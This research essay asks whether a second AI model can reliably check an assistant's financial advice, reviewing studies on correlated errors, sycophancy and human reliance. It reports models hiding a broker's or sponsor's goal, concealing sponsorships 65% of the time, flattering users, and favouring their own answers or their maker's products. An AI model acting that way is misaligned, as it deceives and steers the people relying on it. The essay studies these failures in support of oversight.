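The small model catches more errors, but only about one in eight of its objections would be justified, compared with half of those from the leading model. A program could learn how much weight to give each model from a few hundred questions with known answers. The saver has no such data and would probably start ignoring the objections.

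Other recent results mostly support the sceptics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. A person who reads every answer might do better than the vote, but only by checking the answers against something else.

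*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from events that surprise everyone, but those events also correlate human forecasters' errors. GPT-4o is now an old model.

Asking the models how confident they are may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, both with high confidence. That analysis was exploratory and covered only 46 questions, six of which all four tested models got wrong.

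### A reply from reviews of planted errors

Defenders of second models can accept all of this and still argue that a different model is better than the same one again. Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, described earlier, offers some support. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, and all reviewers received only the finished version. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant.

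The overlap between reviews supports the same conclusion. Song measured it by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. The overlap averaged 52% across pairs of fresh Claude reviews, and 37% to 46% when one of the two reviews came from a different company's model. A different model therefore noticed some errors that Claude was likely to miss again, although part of the gap could come from reviewers finding different numbers of errors.

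This advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. In the run behind the headline result, a single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smallest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than a fresh review by Claude, so using a different model did not by itself improve the score.

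The headline figures are also the highest from several runs, in which mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews matched 30.0% to 42.7%. Song is the only author, and the records of the Claude reviews don't include the raw output needed to verify them.

An automatic procedure matched findings to planted errors, partly by searching for Korean keywords. In the headline run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, so the procedure may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude had also planted the errors, and errors a model inserts on request may be easier or harder to find than those it makes naturally.

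Even the successful pair of reviewers did not miss errors independently. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, but would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses works out to about 0.3, lower than the 0.56 among the leading models that acted as judges. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but models may differ more when finding faults in a long document than when choosing between two answers.

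The kind of material also seems to matter. On code, a fresh Claude review scored 40.7% on Song's combined measure and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%, and every different-model set-up beat every same-model one. Written advice is closer to a tutorial than to code, so this result is mildly encouraging for the saver, but Song did not test these differences for significance.

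The reviewers shared some weaknesses. GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the omissions, and fresh Claude reviews caught 48% and 19%. If models overlook missing points in advice the way they overlook missing functions in code, two models may both check the fees the assistant quoted but miss the saver's credit-card debt.

### What disagreement and agreement tell the user

Correlation between the models' errors makes disagreement rarer, but a disagreement is still equally strong evidence that the assistant is wrong. When two equally accurate models give different answers to a question with two options, exactly one is wrong, and half the time it is the assistant. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that the assistant is wrong from 10% to 50%, at any correlation *r* below 1. With more than two options the chance is higher, because both models may be wrong.

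Engineers have built systems on this principle. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish State Railways used a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results. Neither system had to identify which program was right. The saver can likewise delay the purchase until they have resolved the disagreement by checking the funds' own documents.

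A checker's disagreement can still be mistaken. Song attributed about 9% of the different-model reviewers' false findings to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, and most of these were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. If a checker's objection is that Fund A does not exist, the saver should look it up before changing plans.

The more the models' errors are correlated, the less their agreement should reassure the saver. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time on a two-way choice, agreement lowers the chance of a mistake to 1.2% when their errors are independent, but only to 6.0% when the correlation is 0.5. A saver who wrongly assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. Agreement from a third or fourth model adds even less. Looking up the fees is a better use of the time, since the fund's published charges don't depend on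 what any model learned in training.

The studies of error correlation all measured honest mistakes, so their figures shouldn't be applied to steering. The neutral runs in the index-fund experiment showed that a broker's instruction to sell Fund C doesn't make the question harder for a model that never received it. Second opinions may therefore be better at exposing a hidden goal in the assistant's instructions than at catching the mistakes that capable models share. They offer less protection against a goal from training, which both models may share, or against mistakes in the fund charges that the saver gives to both.

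## What the checker is told and whose interests it serves

Two models whose training has nothing in common could still give the saver the same bad advice if the saver doesn't tell either of them about the credit-card debt. The checker's answer also depends on which company supplies it and whether that company gains from one choice over another.

### What people leave out

A medical study provides a good measurement of how much gets lost when people describe their own problem. It is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the study of medical questions that Bangor University reported on. Three doctors wrote ten everyday cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might name.

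The researchers then gave the cases to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Everyone chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. For comparison, the researchers gave the models the full written cases and ran conversations in which a language model played the patient.

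| Who handled the case | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full written case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model playing the patient, with a chatbot's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

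The transcripts show two separate problems. Given the full case, the models named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time, but in conversations with people they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Much of the first problem would recur if the same person gave a second model the same description. The second arises after the advice arrives, so it doesn't affect what the checker suggests, but the person still has to pick out the right suggestion, now from a longer list.

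By a rough calculation, a checker might do little about the first loss. If missing facts explain the whole fall from 94.9% to the conversations' average of 68.6%, the model received the decisive facts in about 72% of conversations. If a second model is just as good and makes independent errors whenever it has those facts, both models would fail to name a relevant condition in 28% of cases, compared with 31% for one model alone. If both had the full written case, adding the second model would cut failures from 5% to 0.3%.

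That is the pessimistic end of the range, because the models themselves caused some of the failures. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A second opinion has a good chance of catching a mistake like the dark-room advice.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Only seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. This supports ending a blind question by inviting the checker to ask for more information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the researchers found that a model's scores on medical exam questions were a poor predictor of how well people would do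 with its help.

The saver can at least give the checker the funds' documents and a credit-card statement. A person with a headache has no comparable document, so a medical checker depends much more on its own questions.

### Wording that invites agreement

A briefing can also contain too much, such as the answer the person hopes to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that models affirmed users' actions 47% more than people did on a set of open-ended questions. A checker is as likely as an assistant to do this.

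In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much sycophancy depends on the user's wording. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten statements that varied in how sure the speaker sounded. Two grader models scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and other signs of sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain claim.

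Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models without using a grader, by allowing only yes or no as an answer. The 20 decisions ranged from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, and both options were always defensible. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a model's own preference between them cancelled out. When the user announced a settled choice before asking whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. (The match with the other 24 is a coincidence, since one figure is a graded score and the other a share of yes answers.)

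Many newer models are less likely to agree when the user ends with "right?". Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" and 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". Across all the models, "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than "right?". Part of that gap is reasonable, because a model can fairly accept that either option might be better. But a saver who is unsure about Fund C is likely to write tentatively, and a model that resists "right?" could still go along with a tentative suggestion.

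Neutral wording does help. Dubois and colleagues had one model turn the user's statement into a question and pass only the question to a second model. This is close to a blind question, because the second model isn't given the user's belief. It reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. *SWAY* (2026) found that such an instruction left sycophancy largely unchanged in some models and increased it in others. The saver should therefore write "Which of these three funds would you choose?" rather than "I've settled on Fund C, but be honest".

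These experiments used questions without a correct answer, so they don't show how often agreement leads to a harmful choice. Real conversations give some idea of the danger. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), two clinicians examined leading questions about treatments that people had asked chatbots. They agreed that in 18 of the questions (24%), the person was asking for an inappropriate treatment.

People who try to hide their preference can easily leave out too much. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who now asks open questions without any hint of a preferred response "or individual context". Leaving out the preference is sensible, but leaving out the context recreates the problem in the medical study. The saver should leave out the friend who loves Fund C but mention the credit-card debt. The saver should also state any real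 requirement, such as avoiding tobacco shares, as a condition every fund must meet.

Pasting in the assistant's case for Fund C probably also makes the checker more likely to agree with it, since it fills the conversation with confident statements. Dubois et al. and Parikh tested only the user's own wording, so the size of this effect is unknown. Someone may also write a recommendation, or a web page the checker reads, to mislead the checker, so its approval deserves less weight when the material comes from an interested party.

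### Options that never came up

Suppose Fund D follows the same list as the others and charges 0.05% a year, but the assistant compared only A, B and C. A reviewer who reads that comparison may correctly reject Fund C in favour of Fund A, leaving the saver nearly £12,000 better off. The saver still wouldn't learn that Fund D exists, even if every statement in the review were true.

Fund D would add only about £630 over thirty years, so missing it does little harm. But if the assistant had offered only B and C, the saver would end up about £3,600 worse off than with Fund A, even if the reviewer chose correctly between them.

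A blind question exposes the gap only if it doesn't repeat the assistant's shortlist. The sample blind question given earlier names three funds, so it would miss Fund D as well. The saver needs to go back a step:

> I have £10,000 to invest for thirty years in a fund that follows this list of shares. Which funds should I compare, and what does each one charge? Where can I check the charges, and should I do something else with the money first?

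If the checker's list includes Fund D, the saver can ask the assistant why it left that fund out. There may be a good reason, such as a minimum investment of £50,000. The last part of the question also lets the checker raise the credit-card debt, which a comparison of funds would have missed.

The checker may not mention Fund D either. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly recommended well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but that this preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. A small fund company might therefore be left out when the checker lists funds from memory, but be recommended once the model is given its lower fee. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that older models also favoured particular products in investment advice. An independent price-comparison site would be a better place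 to look for missing funds than a third chatbot.

### Checkers that favour their own answers or their maker's products

When one model both writes and reviews an answer, it may approve the answer because it would make the same choices again. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this on medical questions by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside models gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside models did. This happened even when the models weren't shown who wrote each answer, and showing them the names reduced the bias by only about 8%.

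The effect varies a lot between models. *UDA* (2025) found a range from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models underrate their own work. The effect may also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models built on Alibaba's Qwen favored the related model's output in nine of 12 pairings.

Labelling two recommendations "1" and "2", as suggested earlier, therefore doesn't stop a model from favouring the one it wrote. The saver should have a third model compare them if possible.

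A model may also favour its maker's products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much models preferred their own maker's services when writing software, in percentage points after subtracting a control.

| Model and maker | Asked directly | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
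| GPT-5.4, OpenAI | +0.5 (not statistically significant) | +6.9 |

All four showed more of this preference when they worked as agents than when they only answered questions. A few direct questions would therefore be a poor test of a checker that will also act on its conclusions. We can't tell from these numbers whether the makers intended the preference, and the numbers cover programming, where the maker has something to sell. Most model developers don't sell index funds, so the saver has less reason to worry about this than a programmer choosing a cloud service.

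### Sponsors and platforms

Advertising can give a checker an interest in almost any purchase. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a travel assistant's prompt encouraged it to favour certain airlines but did not strictly require it to. A user asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

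In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so checking each fact in the recommendation would not have exposed the problem.

Wu and colleagues tested each model on its own, but their figures suggest what could happen when a platform selects both the assistant and the checker. Suppose a booking site uses GPT-5.1 as the assistant and Grok 4.1 Fast as the checker, and gives both the sponsorship prompt. If the models chose independently, they would agree on the more expensive flight about 41% of the time and on the cheaper one about 9% of the time. More than four-fifths of their agreements would therefore favour the sponsor, even though the two models come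 from rival companies. A checker outside the platform would not receive the sponsorship prompt.

Even a platform with good intentions may not prevent this. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, most favored the customer more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Users can do something about a sponsored assistant directly. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with 12 models and added a short request to the user's message. The table gives the average for the ten models that anyone can download.

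| What the user added | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| A request to act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| A request to ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| A request to pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% |
| A request for a neutral table of every flight, then the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The most effective request also told the model to choose by price, and the price rule worked nearly as well by itself, so the table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. The saver can do the same by asking for all the charges and then for the cheapest fund that follows the list. This is harder for a career decision, where the user may not know which criterion to name. Both flights were also already in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a table would bring back an option the assistant had left out.

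Disclosure seems to help more when it describes the model's goal. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had little effect, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that they marked the product without helping people see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded on policy topics when they knew beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Of those who received this disclosure, 79.1% remembered it afterwards. The two results may not be directly comparable, since one concerns purchases and the other policy views.

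A useful disclosure about a checker would show the saver who wrote the checker's instructions, which funds it could recommend, and whether anyone pays when the saver picks a particular fund. The saver could then see that a broker's "independent review" covers only funds that pay the broker.

Without it, the safer choice is a checker that the saver picks and opens separately from the assistant. That checker wouldn't have the broker's instructions, but it could still be subject to other commercial interests. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues. Two companies with different sponsors would probably promote different funds, and the saver would notice the disagreement. If the same fund manager advertised with both, the saver might see two apparently independent recommendations for Fund C.

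## What people decide when two AI opinions are in front of them

Suppose the saver chooses a checker from an unconnected company and gives it the funds' documents and the credit-card statement, and it recommends Fund A. The saver now has one recommendation for each fund and may still buy Fund C. People in the medical study left many of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their final answers, so a correct second opinion doesn't guarantee a better decision.

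### The judge-advisor experiment

For decades, psychologists have studied how people use advice, usually from human advisers. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can see whether the advice made the person's answer better or worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of the aim, which is for people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

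Researchers can tell whether a person relied on an adviser only when the two disagreed at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes in these cases. Someone with a right answer can keep it or give it up for wrong advice, and someone with a wrong answer can adopt the right advice or reject it.

The saver may not have an answer before asking the assistant, which is often why people ask. Some experiments therefore show participants the assistant's advice immediately and compare those who also get a second opinion with those who don't.

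### Film reviews with a second opinion

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, used this shorter design in three experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Participants decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them had help from a small language model that the researchers had trained for the task, and it classified 15 of the 20 reviews correctly.

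In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another crowd worker's judgement of each review. The researchers picked workers who agreed with the model about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. With the workers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, the rise in under-reliance lowered accuracy by about 4.6 points, while the fall in over-reliance raised it by 3.0. The researchers found no statistically significant change in accuracy in any group. People took longer to decide when the second opinion often disagreed with the model.

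On those figures, showing a second opinion every time would improve decisions only if the assistant were right less than about two-thirds of the time, which is close to the 70% estimated earlier from the COVID-19 debates. But a better checker would raise this threshold because it would object to fewer correct answers. These second opinions were poor. The published agreement rates imply that the group of workers who agreed most with the model was right about 72% of the time and the other two groups about 52% and 42%, when guessing would give 50%.

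The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. Crowd workers wrote all the second opinions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from another AI model and others that they came from a crowd worker. The label made no significant difference overall. All four combinations of label and agreement level increased under-reliance, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. In one of those two, the second opinion was labeled as AI and usually agreed with the first, which is the closest match to an ordinary check. This was also the only combination that didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. A real second model would make different mistakes from a crowd worker, so these results are evidence about the effect of the label but provide very little evidence about AI checkers.

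In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants had to press a button to see a second opinion. Only 34.0% of those offered high-agreement opinions and 38.8% of those offered low-agreement ones ever pressed it, which is low for something so easy to do. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

The encouraging result comes from a smaller comparison, which matched the 31 people who had requested a high-agreement opinion with similar people who had no button to request one. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% against 69%, not a significant difference. The people who asked did so slightly more often when the model was wrong, which may be why asking helped. But they were also less educated on average than those who never asked,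 and matching may not remove every such difference. Among the 44 people who requested low-agreement opinions, under-reliance rose too.

These experiments predate 2025 and used a simple model. The second opinion was just a label, "positive" or "negative", with no reason given. Participants also can't have read much of the 20 reviews, which total at least 5,600 words, because the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds. The results show fairly well how people respond when they glance at two labels, but they are weaker evidence of how a saver would treat two written arguments about a pension.

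### Three advisers, then five

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used the full judge-advisor sequence and made people engage with the advice. Of its 348 participants, 260 took part in the study of panel size. Each made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, picked out the features each adviser had relied on, and then made a final decision.

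The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o then wrote a short, fluent explanation of each prediction, including the wrong ones.

On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. Both differences were statistically significant, but panel size made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. Five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task. Someone who copied a single adviser on every case would have scored 70%, which is better than the typical participant did on the dating task, even with three advisers.

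### When every adviser agrees

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group 37% of the time. It is less clear whether people conform to machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two repeats of Asch's experiment that used robots. Only one found significant conformity.

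Tsuchiya and Baba's participants tended to follow a unanimous panel. The table covers cases where a person's first answer conflicted with the majority of three advisers.

| Task | Kept a right answer, advisers unanimous | Kept a right answer, advisers split 2–1 | Adopted the right answer, advisers unanimous | Adopted the right answer, advisers split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
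| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Most people gave up a right answer when all three advisers were wrong. They were also much more willing to adopt a right answer when all three supported it. Unanimous panels were often right in this experiment, so following them did not reduce accuracy overall. Following them would do more harm with models that share many of their mistakes.

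People were less likely to adopt the answer of a five-adviser panel when one adviser dissented. On reoffending, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% when there was one dissenter. For dating, the figures were 65% and 42%, and for income the drop was not significant. People's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones when the panel split 4–1. However, a single dissenter did not significantly increase how often people kept a correct answer, so the result shows less conformity but not clearly better judgement.

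When the panel split 3–2, advice no longer improved accuracy on any task, and confidence fell significantly on two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information, and some participants did write that disagreement confused them. A 3–2 majority is also a weaker guide than a 4–1 majority, so participants probably had less to gain from the advice.

It isn't clear how much of this was social pressure. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others described counting votes, which is a reasonable way to use several opinions. Feeling pressured was significantly correlated with switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. In another group of 88 people, giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone did not change accuracy or reliance.

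### The assistant right or wrong, the checker for or against

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of visible agreement from the quality of the advice. In the experiment, 240 people received advice from GPT-5.1 and judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Half saw only the model's overall recommendation. The others also saw two separate assessments by the same model, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications.

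One model gave both opinions, so the experiment doesn't test a checker from another company. Its advantage is that the researchers selected the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether to trust the advice.

The next table shows how often people followed the assistant in each of the four possible situations. The film-review figures are calculated from the regression that Lu and colleagues published, for a typical participant and review, with second opinions that usually agreed with the model. In the car column, "agrees" means the two assessments matched.

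| Assistant | Second opinion | Best response | Film reviews | Used cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | Follow | 83%, against 87% without it | 80%, against 71% without it |
| Right | Disagrees | Follow | 67%, against 87% | 69%, against 69% |
| Wrong | Agrees | Reject | 71%, against 79% | 75%, against 63% |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Reject | 55%, against 79% | 53%, against 54% |

The two experiments found nearly opposite results. Disagreement had a large effect on people judging film reviews and none on people judging cars. Visible agreement made people judging cars more trusting and, if anything, made those judging film reviews less trusting. How often people saw disagreement doesn't explain the difference, since the two car assessments conflicted half the time. Perhaps people remember that the assistant can be wrong when they see an outside opinion, but think it is thorough when they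 see extra detail from the same system.

When the assistant is right, a second opinion that agrees can still help someone who would otherwise have rejected the advice, as it did with the cars. When the second opinion objected to a right answer, the film-review participants did 20 points worse, the largest harm in the table.

When both AIs are wrong, they both recommend Fund C to the saver. The car experiment suggests that the second recommendation would make the saver more likely to buy it, and Tsuchiya and Baba's results with unanimous panels suggest the same. But the film-review participants became slightly more careful even in this situation, so a harmful effect is likely but not certain.

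The check is meant for the remaining case, in which the assistant is wrong and the checker disagrees with it. For film reviews, people then followed the assistant 24 percentage points less often, which is a benefit, though they still followed it in more than half of their decisions. But people can't tell whether the assistant is right when the checker disagrees. If the assistant is right in half of all disagreements, as it would be with two options and an equally accurate checker, the film-review figures imply that the check saves about 12 decisions and spoils about 10 in every 100 disagreements. Nearly all of the check's potential benefit is lost because people turn away from the assistant's advice almost as often when it is right.

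People with relevant knowledge can do much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in small teams. In one part of the game, teams agreed on a first answer to each question, then saw answers from two AI advisers, each with an explanation and a confidence score. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. At least one adviser was right on 77.6% of the questions, so the teams did better than they could have by only choosing between the advisers' answers. They switched from a right first answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

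When the advisers disagreed, the quiz teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Quiz players can often recognise a right answer once someone suggests it, and these players also saw how the advisers performed from round to round. A saver who may choose a pension fund only once doesn't get that practice. The study was also small and observational, so it can't establish what caused the improvement.

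Even these players failed to adopt one AI's right answer 64.5% of the time when the other AI confirmed their team's wrong first answer. A saver who already likes Fund C because a friend recommended it is in much the same position when the assistant backs Fund C and the checker backs Fund A. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right first answer more than 10% of the time.

### What to put in front of the person

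In the film-review experiments, people saw only that two opinions differed. Half of the participants in the car experiment also got explanations, but each covered only the evidence behind one assessment. One might describe the paintwork and another the mileage, with nothing about why the two assessments differed. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict itself, and the other experiments give some support for this.

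General explanations mostly make people more willing to follow advice. In the car experiment, they raised accuracy by 2.9 points because people followed right advice more often, but people caught no more of the wrong advice. A display for the saver needs to include evidence against one of the answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped people reject its wrong answers. The study deliberately used hard questions. When people had neither explanations nor sources, they agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, so judging by plausibility did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

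Explanations that cited specific clues in the question, which the quiz players could check, also helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one adviser confirmed the team's answer with 95% confidence and the other disagreed with 80% confidence. The team correctly switched to the less confident adviser's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question. Across the tournament, when the team and the AIs disagreed, choosing the more confident adviser worked little better than chance, so a display that ranks answers by the models' stated confidence could easily mislead people.

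The evidence favours showing the exact point on which the two answers differ, each side's reason, and a fact that would settle it. For the saver, that might look like this:

> The two answers differ on whether Fund C is worth its higher charge. The first recommends Fund C because of its manager's record. The second recommends Fund A because both funds follow the same list of shares, but Fund A costs 0.1% a year and Fund C costs 1.2%. You can settle this by checking each fund's own documents for the list it follows, its charges, and its returns after charges.

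Like the monitor warnings with instructions on what to do next, this gives the saver a task. It also limits the damage from a false alarm. If the checker has misread Fund A's charge, the saver will see the mistake when they check the document. No experiment has tested a display with all of these parts. Mishra and colleagues also cite work in which adding each model's reasons to a simple disagreement signal sometimes increased over-reliance, so the reasons should be short and the fact to check should be easy to find.

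Facts can't settle some disagreements, such as whether to invest the money or keep it for a house deposit. The display should then show that the choice depends on the saver's plans, because presenting the disagreement as factual would send the saver to the wrong documents.

Agreement between two models may also persuade people more than it should. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would keep matching answers from adding unearned confidence, although a saver who knows that a check has run may take silence as approval. Warning people to discount opinions that aren't independent may not be enough, because the same researchers cite evidence that people still treat them as confirmation. A more practical display would show what the agreement is based on. If both models recommend Fund C using the fee table that the assistant supplied, the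 saver should see a note that neither has checked the table and a link to the fund's published charges.

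## Whether people run the check or skip it

Showing two conflicting answers clearly doesn't help a saver who never asks for the second one. One view is that savers should decide when to ask, because they know that a question about their pension matters more than one about a recipe. The opposing view is that software should run the check automatically, because someone who trusts a steered assistant has no reason to ask. Which is better depends largely on how often people check now and whether they check the answers that need it.

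### What people say and what they do

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About 56% of employees said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. 66% admitted having relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, though 24% had done so only rarely and 42% at least sometimes. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so the answers are nearly two years old.

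Other surveys give very different figures. In a poll by F-Secure (2026), which sells security software and so has an interest in the subject, 89.5% of users said that checking an answer was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly, and 35.5% said they rarely or never did. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) reports that 93% to 100% of students who used a model for an assignment said they verified its output. Their most common method was to reason through the answer themselves, which is worth doing but isn't a second opinion. Students can also test a program by running it, but savers have no similar way to test advice about a pension.

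People can overstate how carefully they check advice, and conversation records avoid this problem. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations that a user could have checked. Most came from conversations that users had shared publicly, and the rest from people who had agreed to let researchers collect their chats. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, while in the others the user carried on without doing so.

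The true rate of second-opinion checks could be higher or lower than this figure. The records don't show whether someone opened another website before replying. A user who typed "Are you sure?" was also counted as checking, although the question went back to the same assistant. If a broker has told that assistant to promote Fund C, it gives its second answer under the same instructions as its first.

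In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the web pages that 199 participants opened while answering six factual questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. A button under the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could use any other source. Eighty-two participants opened an ordinary website or search page for every question, 63 never did, and only 54 checked some answers and not others.

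| Evidence | What counted as checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, survey | Verifying accuracy before using the output | About 56% say they do so mostly or always |
| F-Secure, company poll | Checking chatbot answers | 29.9% say regularly, 35.5% rarely or never |
| Computer science students, survey | Any method, including thinking it through | 93% to 100% say they do |
| Biswas and Lin, conversation records | Questioning or disputing the answer in the next message | 28.7% of replies |
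| Yazan and colleagues, tracked browsing | Opening an ordinary website or search page | 41% of people on every question, 32% on none |

The tracked figures probably overstate how often people ordinarily check. Participants knew that the software they had installed was recording their browsing, they earned a small bonus for each question they answered, and the search button was right in front of them. Even so, almost a third never used an ordinary website. Opening a second AI source, which is closer to a second-opinion check, was less common, and the most common number of questions on which participants did so was zero.

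### Whether people check the right answers

It may be sensible to skip most checks. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of chatbot messages in information searches contain a claim worth checking, which is more than anyone could look up. They also cite an experiment in which people using a chatbot visited fewer outside websites than people using a search engine but chose equally well.

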